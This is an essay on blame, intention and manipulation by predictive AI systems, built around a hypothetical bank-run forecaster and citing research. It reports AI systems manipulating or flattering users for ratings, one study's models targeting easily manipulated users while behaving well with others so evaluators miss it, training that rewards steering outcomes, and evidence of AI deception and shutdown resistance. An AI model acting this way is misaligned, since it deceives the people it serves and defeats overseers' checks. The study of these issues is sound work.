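
A further experiment with 334 people makes it less likely that the government had taken over some of the workers' blame, as these figures might suggest. This time the government always plotted a raid, but the workers attacked either the village it had chosen or a different one. Participants blamed the workers slightly less for attacking the chosen village (3.89 compared with 4.27), while the government's rating hardly changed (6.05 compared with 6.01). In later experiments with more stories, blame for the workers and their counterparts varied with how far participants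 thought the person in the background had made them act, but not with how badly participants thought that person had behaved. This correlation does not prove that one judgment produced the other.

The experiments also do not show how people would judge Bruno. The plotting government intended and foresaw the raid, while the careless one did neither. No story had a government that foresaw the raid without intending it, so the results cannot show whether intention or foresight made the difference.

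### Whether blame has to be divided

Blomberg argues that each person's blame for a wrong depends on what that person intended and knew, so the service need not carry less responsibility because the depositors carry more. Many people assume otherwise, following what Blomberg calls the "pie model", in which each wrong has a fixed amount of blame to be divided among everyone involved. The model suggests that Stringer can be fully to blame in Deception only because Omar, who was deceived, is less to blame there. On Blomberg's view, Stringer is no less guilty because Omar made up his own mind, nor is Omar because Stringer spoke to him.

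English and American courts usually treat causal responsibility in a similar way. According to the entry on Gardner's website, everyone who contributed substantially to a harm is by default responsible for all of it, and the victim can claim her full damages from any of them. The contributors may then have to divide the damages among themselves because the money is a fixed amount, but this does not imply that blame is also a fixed amount.

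Without the pie model, Carla and a speculator who used her forecast to spread rumours could both be fully to blame for the bank's failure, and neither can reduce their own blame by pointing to the other. But if Bruno had good enough reason to publish, and the depositors had good enough reason to withdraw, the bank could fail because of what they all did without any of them deserving blame.

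## Whether a predictive system can foresee or intend

Carla and Bruno are people, so they can clearly expect a run or want one. It is less clear what it would mean for a program that sets the figure to do either. A program may publish the same number as someone who had thought hard about depositors, even if it represents nothing about them.

### Three ways to anticipate a run

People who say that a machine anticipated a reaction may mean that it forecast the reaction before answering. Part of Version B's code does this explicitly by estimating withdrawals for each figure it might publish. A neural network gets its behaviour from training rather than from written rules, and no part of it is labelled as a forecast. Investigators can still test it by telling it that only the regulator will see the figure. If it then gives ten percent instead of forty, its output depends on the stated audience.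 They would have stronger evidence of a forecast if they found internal activity that tracked the expected withdrawals, altered it, and saw the published figure change.

A system can learn which outputs work without predicting what they will cause, so a change in the figure does not prove foresight. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, gives the example of "model-free" reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards without building an explicit model of its surroundings. Such programs have reached superhuman levels in several games. To test for foresight, investigators could announce that every deposit is now fully insured. A system that predicts reactions can adjust its figure at once, while one that has only learned which outputs work will need retraining.

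People may also say that a machine foresaw a reaction when they mean only that it could have forecast the reaction if asked. A language model might look at the bank's books and put the chance of failure at ten percent, then describe a run in detail when asked how depositors will take the news. The second answer shows that the model had the information available, but not that it used the information in the first answer. People also often know things that don't occur to them at the time. Whoever asked the first question could easily have asked about the depositors as well.

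Finally, the reaction may have been foreseeable only to the designer. A spreadsheet that divides bad loans by capital cannot predict a run, whatever anyone asks it, and version A may be no more than such a spreadsheet. Any evidence of foresight then concerns what people knew, such as a memo noting that earlier figures kept coming out too low.

### A formal test for intention

Computer scientists have tried to define intention so that it applies to programs as well as people. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, starts with an agent that has probabilities for what its actions will cause and a utility, or score, for each way things could turn out. Suppose it does a when it could have done a′. Leaving out some detail, it intends to affect a set of results O if

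EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed as a would have made it)

and no smaller set of results would be enough. EU is expected utility. In words, if the results were guaranteed anyway, some other action would have served at least as well.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would not start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy it.

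The definition refers to sets of results because people can act for several reasons, none sufficient alone. Alice gives to charity to help others, to look good and to save tax, and would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. She intends all three, but not the newsletter she receives as a donor, because the three benefits explain the gift without it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that the agent intends the best of the results it thinks possible. Ward and colleagues object with the case of a video service that earns its score when a user watches. A user who falls asleep with the app open provides the best possible result, though the service cannot make anyone fall asleep. The older definition implies that the service intends the viewing only when the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues therefore apply the test separately to each set of circumstances:

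E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as under π in circumstances W]

Here π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), π′ is an alternative policy, and Y and W must both be as small as possible. They prove that an agent can intend a result in this sense only if, according to its own model of the world, its action is a cause of that result.

### The test applied to the bank forecast

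Version A cannot intend the withdrawals because its model contains no link from the forecast to them. A version C whose owner has bet against the bank easily passes the test for intending the run, because if the run were guaranteed, a forecast of ten percent, or no forecast, would serve just as well as forty percent.

Suppose the withdrawals that version B's forecast of forty percent would cause were certain to happen whatever B forecast. The chance of failure would then be forty percent, and a forecast of ten percent would be thirty points too low. Forty percent would still be the most accurate forecast, so B does not intend the withdrawals. This matches the earlier conclusion about Bruno.

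The version that favours panic is harder. It publishes 0.95 for the slightly weaker of the panic-prone banks. The table also includes two combinations of figure and reaction that would not normally occur.

| Published figure | Readers | Chance of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Panic | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| 0.10 | Calm | 0.10 | 0.0900 |
| 0.10 | Panic anyway | 0.95 | 0.7700 |
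| 0.95 | Calm anyway | 0.10 | 0.8125 |

If the panic were guaranteed, publishing 0.10 would score very badly and 0.95 would score best, so on this test the system does not intend the panic. That seems wrong, because the panic is how the system gets the better score. The test gives this result because the panic improves the score only when the forecast predicts it.

Ward and colleagues discuss a related idea, an incentive to control something. Roughly, an agent has this incentive if it would matter to the agent to be able to set that thing separately from everything else its action affects. It would matter a great deal here, since with 0.95 already published, calm readers would raise the error from 0.0475 to 0.8125. But an honest version B also needs its readers to react as predicted, so both systems have this incentive and it cannot be used to distinguish them.

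A more detailed model distinguishes them by treating the two parts of expected squared error, the uncertainty of the outcome and the forecast's distance from the true chance, as separate results. If the low uncertainty that comes with a panic were guaranteed, publishing 0.10 with calm readers would also score 0.0475, so the system intends to make the outcome that certain. The panic is a necessary means to that certainty, and Ashton includes a rule that the necessary means to an intended result are also intended. The honest version B is not rewarded for certainty, so this reasoning does not apply to it.

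So whether the definition covers the panic-favouring system depends on how someone builds the model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge this kind of dependence. In one of their trolley cases, an agent diverts a trolley so that it hits a man and stops before reaching five others. The agent intends only the collision if the collision and the man's death are separate events in the model, but intends the death if they are a single event. This is the closeness problem again, which the mathematics does not solve.

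Ashton's own definition, which draws on criminal law, is much broader. An agent directly intends a result if it had a choice, could observe or infer the result, could foresee causing it, and either aimed at it or had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause it. Ashton calls this last possibility "implicit aim" and defends it with the example of someone who knowingly fires a loaded gun at another person's head. Version B could have stayed silent, so it would directly intend the run, and the definition would not distinguish B from C. The definition may be sensible as a safety rule for machines, though Ashton notes that a self-driving car following it too strictly might never leave the garage. But it can't settle what it is to aim at something, because it assumes an answer to the very question that Sidgwick and the defenders of double effect were arguing about.

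### Reading intentions from behaviour

Usually nobody can write down a trained system's utilities, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural version of the test, in which an observer guarantees a result and checks whether the system changes its behaviour.

They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. A program trained on such levels kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so it had not been running there to get the coin. A program trained with coins in varied places went to the coin wherever it was.

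Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

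Another result shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added, in English, that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what it was translating until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the extra sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive.

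An investigator of the bank forecast would face the same difficulty. She would have to guarantee exactly the withdrawals that a forecast of forty percent would have caused. If she only told the system that a run had started, even an honest forecaster would change its figure, because the bank would now be in more danger.

### How training can reward influence

Developers may unintentionally reward a system for influencing its readers. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied how this happens. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own later inputs, as when a recommender changes what its users like.

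In one experiment, a simple program repeatedly chose between two actions. One gave more immediate reward but reduced the reward available at the next step. The researchers set the program to count only its immediate reward, so it should always have chosen that action. They then added an outer loop that ran many such programs side by side and replaced the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. Some programs now gave up immediate reward for more reward later, because the outer loop was more likely to copy programs that did so. This behaviour disappeared when the researchers kept moving the programs between different copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own influence. In a simulation of content recommendation, systems with a strong outer loop improved their results partly by changing the simulated users.

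These were toy environments, but the same thing could happen at a forecasting company. Suppose the company tries ten models on different banks and each year keeps the ones with the best record. It would tend to keep models that set off panics, even if no model's own training had rewarded causing a panic.

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine trained only to predict accurately. People act on its predictions, so if it predicts that stocks will rise, they rise. Its makers come to worry that it could lower its error by steering events.

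Some readers of the story replied that such a machine would not look for self-fulfilling predictions by default. It might know about a metal box that makes forecasts, but it would have no reason to treat that box differently from anything else. It also could not use its own answer as evidence while still working the answer out. Others objected that training favours simple models, and that using the same machinery to predict and to represent the predictor is simpler than keeping two copies.

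The outcome probably depends more on the training data than on whether the machine recognizes itself. If its predictions affect the data later used to score it, training will favour any model that happens to make self-fulfilling predictions, because they come true. That pressure is absent if the developers train it on old records that it cannot affect and then stop training. Even so, a person who often does what the machine predicts becomes more predictable, and a machine that keeps learning from that person will settle into the pattern, so the two reach a fixed point that nobody was looking for.

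### Removing the choice between fixed points

In the unreviewed preprint *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) argues that the influence of predictions is not a problem in itself, since people consult a forecaster in order to act on the answer. The danger, Heitzig argues, is that a capable system could learn to choose among several fixed points for reasons of its own.

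Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her company is to succeed. Investors will read the answer too. Announcing 0.1 makes 0.1 correct, announcing 0.9 makes 0.9 correct, and 0.8 also works, though only precariously. Whichever figure the system gives, it is deciding the company's prospects on grounds that her question did not supply. She could ask how likely success would be if nobody read the answer, but somebody will read it, so the reply would describe a world she is not in. (Version A's ten percent has this fault.)

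Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities instead, by a rule laid down in advance. If f(C) is the chance of the event once the system has announced the set C, the report should satisfy

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

A reader may narrow the set to any part of it, C′, and act on that part. The set must contain every chance that can result from this, and no others. Several sets can meet this condition, but Heitzig proves that there is always a smallest one. The system must report that set, so it has no choice among them.

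If the system has to answer with an interval, and readers react in a reasonably regular way, the interval runs from the chance of the event when the system says nothing to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach from that starting figure. For version B's bank, the answer is "between ten and forty percent". For the bank with three fixed points, it is just five percent, provided that depositors stay calm when the service is silent. Heitzig also offers a variant in which the interval has to include every self-fulfilling figure. For that bank, it would run from five to ninety-five percent, which would not help a depositor and might frighten her.

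The plain rule depends heavily on how people react to silence. If a service that publishes every morning suddenly gives no answer, depositors may assume the worst, and the interval would then start from panic. An honest interval can also start a bank run. Heitzig's proposal prevents the system from choosing a panic for its own reasons, but someone still has to decide to adopt the rule and publish the result.

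### Removing the stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes consequence-invariant training, which is meant to ensure that the system has nothing to gain from one outcome over another. Every adjustment to the system depends only on a fixed set of data and on its starting assumptions, never on what happened after it published something. The rule also covers the choice of later models, so a company could not keep whichever one had the best published record, which blocks the route that Krueger and colleagues found.

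When several answers would each come true, though, the absence of a reward does not determine which one to publish. According to Heitzig, the research programme behind this design currently leaves one step to audited human judgement, and his rule would supply a fixed criterion for that step. With human judgement, somebody can consider the depositors, whom Heitzig's rule leaves out, but there is again a choice that someone has to defend.

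Bengio and colleagues add a further safeguard. Before releasing an answer, their system predicts how much the release would raise the odds of specified harms, compared with saying nothing, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. At version B's bank, publishing a forecast of 40 percent raises the odds of failure sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3. At the weaker panic-prone bank, publishing 95 percent raises them 171-fold, while publishing 10 percent leaves them unchanged. A suitable threshold would block the 95 percent forecast and allow the 10 percent one. Whether it would also block version B's forecast depends on where the designers set it.

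Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given certain assumptions about training and about how rare such predictors are. They have not specified a complete way to prepare the data, and their argument does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. If the design works, the system will forecast reactions to its own answers without preferring any of them. Its operators could then hardly claim that those reactions were unforeseen.

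### Whether any present system intends anything

Some researchers think words like "intends" should not be applied to these systems. Murray Shanahan argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a language model's basic task is to predict which words are likely to come next. It can produce a sentence about wanting something because people write such sentences. Its apparent aims can also change with a line of text. GPT-4 steered a conversation towards fruit because Ward and colleagues had told it to make the user say "banana". Bratman's bomber, by contrast, has a plan that shapes his other plans and survives changes in the conversation. A forecasting program may have even less of an aim than a language model, since its makers chose the measure of accuracy.

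The functional reply is that intention depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. Ashton mentions New Caledonian crows, which make hooks to pull grubs out of trees, and companies, which the law can convict of crimes that require a state of mind. If a program selects outputs because of the results it predicts, and changes those outputs when the results are guaranteed or out of reach, it has the features of intention that matter for predicting and controlling its behavior. Aims that come from instructions still count as aims, since employees get many of theirs that way.

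This reply is convincing for systems that pass the test reliably, but it is uncertain how many do. Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how well language models fit their assumption that an agent adapts in the best way to any change. Bengio and colleagues cite growing evidence that AI systems deceive people and resist being shut down, which makes it harder to treat talk of aims as a figure of speech. They also think models may pick up such drives by imitating human writing. Shanahan's point explains where the behaviour could come from, but an aim picked up by imitation can still start a run, just as any other aim can.

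### Foresight without concern

Even if version B foresees the run, it may not be the kind of thing people can sensibly blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a "degree of blameworthiness" that doesn't require intention. It measures how much an action raised the probability of a bad result compared with an alternative, and is reduced if the alternative would have been burdensome. Compared with silence, B's forecast scores 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, before any reduction for the burden of staying silent.

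That number does not measure blame in the ordinary sense. By the same definition, someone who diverts a trolley to save five people is fully blameworthy for the death of the one person it kills, although most people think diverting it is reasonable. Beckers treats responsibility for an outcome as something that comes before blame and does not guarantee it, so a machine could meet his conditions for responsibility and still be exempt from blame.

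Philosophers have debated a similar question about psychopaths, who may know how much harm they will do and not care. Neil Levy argues that psychopaths are not blameworthy, because they cannot grasp what makes harming people wrong and so cannot show the kind of ill will that blame responds to. Matthew Talbert thinks they can be blameworthy. If a psychopath sees that an act will hurt you and counts that as no reason against it, he has made a judgment about you that you can resent, even if he could not have judged otherwise.

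Version B is exempt on Levy's view, and probably on Talbert's as well. A psychopath weighs reasons but gives other people's pain no weight, while version B does not weigh reasons at all, so a depositor's loss cannot count for or against a figure. A system that could recognize those losses as harms, weigh them against the value of accuracy and publish anyway would be closer to Talbert's case. Critics could then say that it had disregarded the depositors, though people would still dispute whether it understood what it was disregarding.

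Blaming someone also usually involves demanding something of them, such as an apology or a change of heart. Developers can retrain version B to stop causing runs, but it will not have accepted anyone's complaint. A depositor who says the forecast gave no weight to her savings is right, and the people who chose what it would measure could have given them some weight.

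## When predicting a person's reaction becomes manipulation

Anyone who can hold a conversation predicts how others will take her words. A doctor with bad news thinks about when to give it and how to phrase it, and she would be a worse doctor if she didn't. So predicting a reaction, or even choosing words based on that prediction, can't by itself be manipulation.

Most philosophers distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but they disagree about what it is. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; revised March 2026) lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative. In one, Irving gets Tonya to change her plans by drawing her attention to something she fears about them and heightening that fear.

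Carla, the analyst who wants to frighten depositors into leaving the bank, could do much the same. Suppose insurance covers deposits up to a limit, so small savers would get all their money back after a failure and large savers might not. Carla tries two alerts on a few hundred depositors. Both put the bank's chance of failure at forty percent, but the second adds, "Picture your card being refused at the supermarket." Twice as many people withdraw after the second, so she sends it to everyone. Forty percent is correct once readers have reacted, and nothing in the alert is false, but the alert doesn't mention the insurance.

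Carla might say that she had to word the alert somehow, and that any wording would have influenced people. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how someone presents a choice, often argue this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with a story about Jones, who is on a train so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse what he did to his rival.

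### Several accounts of one alert

According to an old idea, manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as people imagine, making them buy a drink without noticing why. This idea doesn't cover the alert, because Carla's readers notice it and think about their savings before they act. A looser version counts any non-rational influence, such as a vivid image, as manipulation. That covers the alert, but it also covers graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, which don't seem manipulative even when they tell the viewer nothing new.

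A good deal of manipulation is done openly. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone makes no secret of what he wants. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), however, defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Carla's readers can see that the alert is alarming, but not that she tested it on people like them or that she wants them to leave. Still, it would be odd if she could clear herself by adding a line at the bottom explaining how she chose the wording.

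Other philosophers think of manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the intimidated patient agrees to take it. The doctor has made refusing worse for the patient. Carla's wording doesn't make staying with the bank any worse, but publishing the alert does, because each withdrawal it prompts makes it riskier to leave money there.

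This is closer to manipulating a situation than a mind. Joel Rudinow described a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and fools a police officer into thinking he is suicidal. The psychiatrist on duty isn't fooled, but her hospital's rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. A depositor who sees through Carla's alert is in the psychiatrist's position. She may feel no fear and still have to withdraw her money because other people will withdraw theirs.

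In his own account, first published in 1996, Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, when someone dwells on something that matters little to her choice. This account fits the small savers. They fear losing money that the insurance would replace, and the supermarket scene distracts them from the insurance.

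Noggle judges whether influence is manipulative by the influencer's own standards. If Carla sincerely believed that every depositor stood to lose everything, she would be mistaken about the small savers but would not be manipulating them. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which a sincere person can manipulate others by mistake.

Manipulation does not always involve trickery. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a politician who makes sexist comments because he expects his opponents' anger to win him votes. He exploits their anger even though it is reasonable. Carla's large savers are also right to worry, because they could lose money.

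Moti Gorin's account of manipulation covers the large savers. He suggests that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, such as when a politician uses good arguments only because they happen to win votes. Carla chose her alert by counting withdrawals, and she would have sent the same alert at a bank where the insurance covered everyone in full if the test had come out the same way. Massimo Renzo would probably disagree about the large savers. He holds that manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. A large saver who withdraws because her bank may fail is doing neither.

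According to Klenk, manipulators do not care whether their method shows you good reasons to act, and would keep it as long as it worked. Someone who is persuading you wants you to act because you see such reasons, so she would change her method if it did not show you any. By this test, Carla manipulates all her readers, including those who are right to leave. Bruno wants savers to have an accurate figure, so he does not manipulate them, provided that he would change his wording if he found that it confused them.

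The test has a gap, which Klenk illustrates with Mr Spock from *Star Trek*. If you could influence Spock only through written proofs, every method open to you would show him reasons, so your influence would never count as manipulative under the test, however cynical you were. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) instead counts influence as manipulative when the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of method.

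Klenk's view is hard to apply to ordinary advertising. He says a marketer can put up a poster describing the real benefits of a medicine without manipulating anyone, even if she does not care about the people who see it. But if she would have replaced the poster with a catchy tune had the tune sold more, she seems no different from Gorin's politician. Either many honest advertisements are manipulative, or the fact that the poster informs people matters more than Klenk allows.

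Some philosophers have given up looking for a definition. Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that influences are more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features they have, such as exploiting psychological weaknesses, being hard to see through, and having effects the person doesn't want. He compares manipulating people to operating machines. Carla's alert has most of these features, while a plain forecast from Bruno has few. Cohen also thinks that manipulation isn't typically bad, because people use mild forms of it all the time to put each other at ease.

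### When fear is a fitting response

Fear is fitting when it is in proportion to a real danger. By this standard, frightening people is sometimes a way of informing them. A smoker who knows the statistics but has never taken them seriously may become as worried as she ought to be when she sees a picture of a diseased lung, even though she learns no new facts from it.

Carla's alert could do the same for a large saver who had shrugged off the figure of forty percent, but not for a small saver with little to lose. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the reader would still be afraid after learning the relevant facts that the sender already knew. Hearing about the insurance would calm a small saver but not a large one. A sender who relies on a fear that the missing fact would remove is exploiting that fear.

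Self-fulfilling forecasts complicate this because they can create the danger that makes the fear fitting. Before Carla published her alert, the bank had a ten percent chance of failing. A large saver who reads the alert and becomes as frightened as a forty percent chance warrants has made no mistake, so on Noggle's account Carla has not tricked her. But Carla is a little like someone who sets fire to a theatre and then shouts "Fire!" His warning is true and the audience is right to run, but he was wrong to light the fire. Carla creates the danger by issuing the warning, so nobody can blame her for one and excuse her for the other.

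Bruno's forecast raises the danger too, but he doesn't use the danger or the fear to get people to leave, so if he is to blame, it is not for manipulation.

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong overall. An interrogator, for example, could surely be justified in manipulating a terrorist into revealing where he has hidden a bomb, though many would add that the interrogator should use an honest method if one would work just as well. Likewise, a version C that publishes two percent to keep depositors calm may save the bank, but it gives them a false figure to control what they do, and its owner would need to explain why no more honest option was available. Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation is a separate wrong. In her view, it is wrong only when it violates some other right, so a depositor with a complaint against Carla would have to name that right.

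### Manipulation without a plan

People can manipulate each other without a plan. Marcia Baron argues that manipulators need not intend to lead anyone astray. It is enough that they aim, perhaps without being aware of it, to get someone to do what they want and are reckless about how they do it.

Bruno lacks the first part of this combination because, even if he words his forecast carelessly, he isn't trying to get depositors to do anything. Suppose an editor at the forecasting service wants more people to open the alerts, discovers that frightening headlines work, and doesn't think about their other effects. On Baron's view, she manipulates readers into opening the alerts, and the withdrawals that follow are a side effect she never wanted. So someone can cause a panic by manipulating people without intending the panic. Her manipulation makes the editor harder to excuse than Bruno, who at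 least took care to inform people.

Kate Manne suggests that people can behave manipulatively without consciously intending to, and even while consciously intending not to. Her character Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who, she feels, do not pay her enough attention. The presents make them feel guilty, and this is plausibly why she gives them, although she does not consciously intend it. Anyone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention can reply that Joan is not manipulating her relatives. But that reply is awkward in the case of young children, who seem to manipulate their parents before they can make complicated plans.

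### Whether a machine can manipulate

Suppose a program replaces the editor. It tries many headlines and keeps the ones people open most, which turn out to be the frightening ones. Nobody at the company wanted to frighten anyone, and the program may not want anything. Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulative Machines*, tentatively favour changing the concept of manipulation to make better sense of such cases.

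Cardiff University's blog post *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which an engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to show people videos that interest them, measuring interest by how long they watch. The algorithm ends up showing videos that urge insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos, and others are appalled but keep watching. At least the appalled viewers seem to have been manipulated, but it is hard to call the engineer the manipulator because he had no idea this would happen.

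If we drop the requirement of intention and define manipulation as any influence that bypasses rational decision-making, far too much counts as manipulation. Suppose Daniel, who has been sober for three months, sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger has influenced him in a way that bypasses his reason, but has not manipulated him.

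Pepp and colleagues therefore add the condition that the behaviour must occur partly because it tends to influence people in this way. The effect on Daniel is not why the stranger looks that way, whereas the algorithm shows the videos partly because of their effect on viewers. Pepp and colleagues conclude that the algorithm itself manipulates people. Sven Nyholm speaks more cautiously of "manipulation-like" influence, and one could also insist that manipulation requires a mind.

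The added condition handles version A well. Version A would publish the same figure even if nothing could frighten its readers, so, like the stranger, it frightens people by accident. The program that keeps the most-opened headlines is like the Instagram algorithm. But version B publishes forty percent partly because that figure frightens people, since the figure would be wrong if they weren't afraid. If frightened withdrawals bypass reason, the condition seems to make version B a manipulator too, even though it is honest.

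Klenk separates them better by replacing intention with function, so that an influence can have a purpose even if nobody intended it. For example, a website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of keeping customers, whatever its designers intended. Klenk counts influence as manipulative if its function is to affect people and the way it does so isn't explained by the aim of showing them reasons. Version B's function is to report the bank's chances, which it can only do accurately if it takes its readers' fear into account. But if a system survives a yearly selection partly because the panics it causes improve its record, then causing panic is arguably one of its functions.

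This reply clears Daniel's stranger of manipulation, but it may still count too many machines as manipulative. Developers train chatbots partly to give answers that people like. If that training explains an answer, even a helpful and accurate one might count as manipulation. Klenk admits that avoiding such an overly broad classification of generative AI "remains a key challenge". A developer could reduce the problem by rewarding a system for explanations that help people judge for themselves, which would give the system the function of revealing reasons.

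In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk also separates being manipulated from being the target of a manipulator. He argues that people's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, and that technology can make such injustices possible. On that view, a depositor could rightly complain that she was manipulated even if the company truthfully says that nobody and nothing was manipulating her.

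### What experiments have found

Training a model for approval can produce manipulation that no developer asked for. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users into giving good ratings. Even when only two percent of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else, so a developer who looked only at average behaviour could have missed the manipulation.

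Those users were simulated, but a milder case involved real ones. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments in which Google DeepMind researchers tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided money between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two food supplements. About a third then read cards that argued for one side. The rest discussed the question with the model, which secretly argued for one side. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics in half of these conversations,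 and in the other half gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

The table shows how many of the participants who began on the opposite side had switched by the end, calculated from the study's counts.

| Subject | Read cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

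On finance and policy, the model changed more minds than the cards did, but telling it to manipulate made no significant difference to how many people switched. On health, it did make a significant difference. Because the cards were one-sided too, the model's advantage over them may be due in large part to conversation being interactive. The figures therefore show that the model could influence people, but not that it did so through manipulation.

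Akbulut and colleagues also counted the tactics in the conversations about policy. The model used at least one of eight, including appeals to fear and guilt, in 30.3 percent of its replies when instructed to use them and in 8.8 percent when given only a goal. In later simulated conversations, where another model played the participant, the rates were 64.5 percent with instructions and 22.3 percent with only a goal, but 1.9 percent when the model's task was just to help the participant decide. Giving the model a result to achieve was therefore enough to make these tactics much more common.

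Appeals to fear were among the most frequent tactics, but people were less likely to adopt the model's view in conversations that contained them. The model may have used fear mainly on people who were already resisting, so this doesn't prove that fear backfires. Conversations in which the model disparaged a group of people, or cast doubt on sources such as the news, were more likely to change minds. These correlations are exploratory, and they rely on another language model to identify the tactics. That model was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but only 57 percent of the time when measured against ordinary people's judgments of difficult ones.

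A forecaster should therefore not assume that a frightening message will work. If Carla's alert had affected no one, she would still have tried to manipulate people. Akbulut and colleagues call this a harm of process because the attempt fails to respect people's ability to think for themselves. They distinguish it from the harm that follows if the attempt succeeds.

### The European ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate clause covers systems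 that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation.

The words "or the effect" mean that a company cannot escape the ban just by showing that it did not want to distort anyone's behaviour. European Commission guidelines, also from February 2025, say that a system can use manipulative techniques without anyone intending it to, for instance because it learned them in training, even though the ban's word "purposefully" seems to require intent. The guidelines also leave lawful persuasion outside the ban.

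The program that keeps the most-opened headlines could fall under Article 5 if it frightened small savers into a run by drawing their attention away from the insurance. The small savers might lose nothing, but harm to other people also counts, including large savers who reach the bank too late. Nobody would have to prove that the company wanted a run. Version B could cause an equally damaging run, and would predict that one was likely. But the ban probably does not apply to it if it publishes an accurate figure in plain words and mentions the insurance, because it is hard to argue that this impairs anyone's ability to make an informed decision.

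## Warnings that are true and frightening

A forecaster can publish an accurate figure in plain words, without manipulating anyone, and still frighten people into harming themselves or each other. Withholding the figure avoids that harm but can hurt other people. If a forecaster doesn't warn depositors about a weak bank and it fails anyway, those who would have moved their savings lose them. A forecaster who can predict a bank run can usually predict those losses too.

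Courts have sometimes required a warning from people who did not create the danger. In 1969 a student in California told a psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman, who was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police questioned him and let him go, nobody warned her, and about two months later he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens, which can mean warning her. The judges accepted that therapists are often wrong about who will turn violent, but considered unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that other warnings might save.

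### What a warning can cost

Whether the price is reasonable depends partly on the numbers. Suppose a disaster would kill 1,000 people in a town if nobody warned them and 100 if somebody did. The evacuation itself kills 5, whether or not the disaster comes. (Real evacuations do kill people. More than fifty patients died during or soon after the evacuation of hospitals and nursing homes near the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011.)

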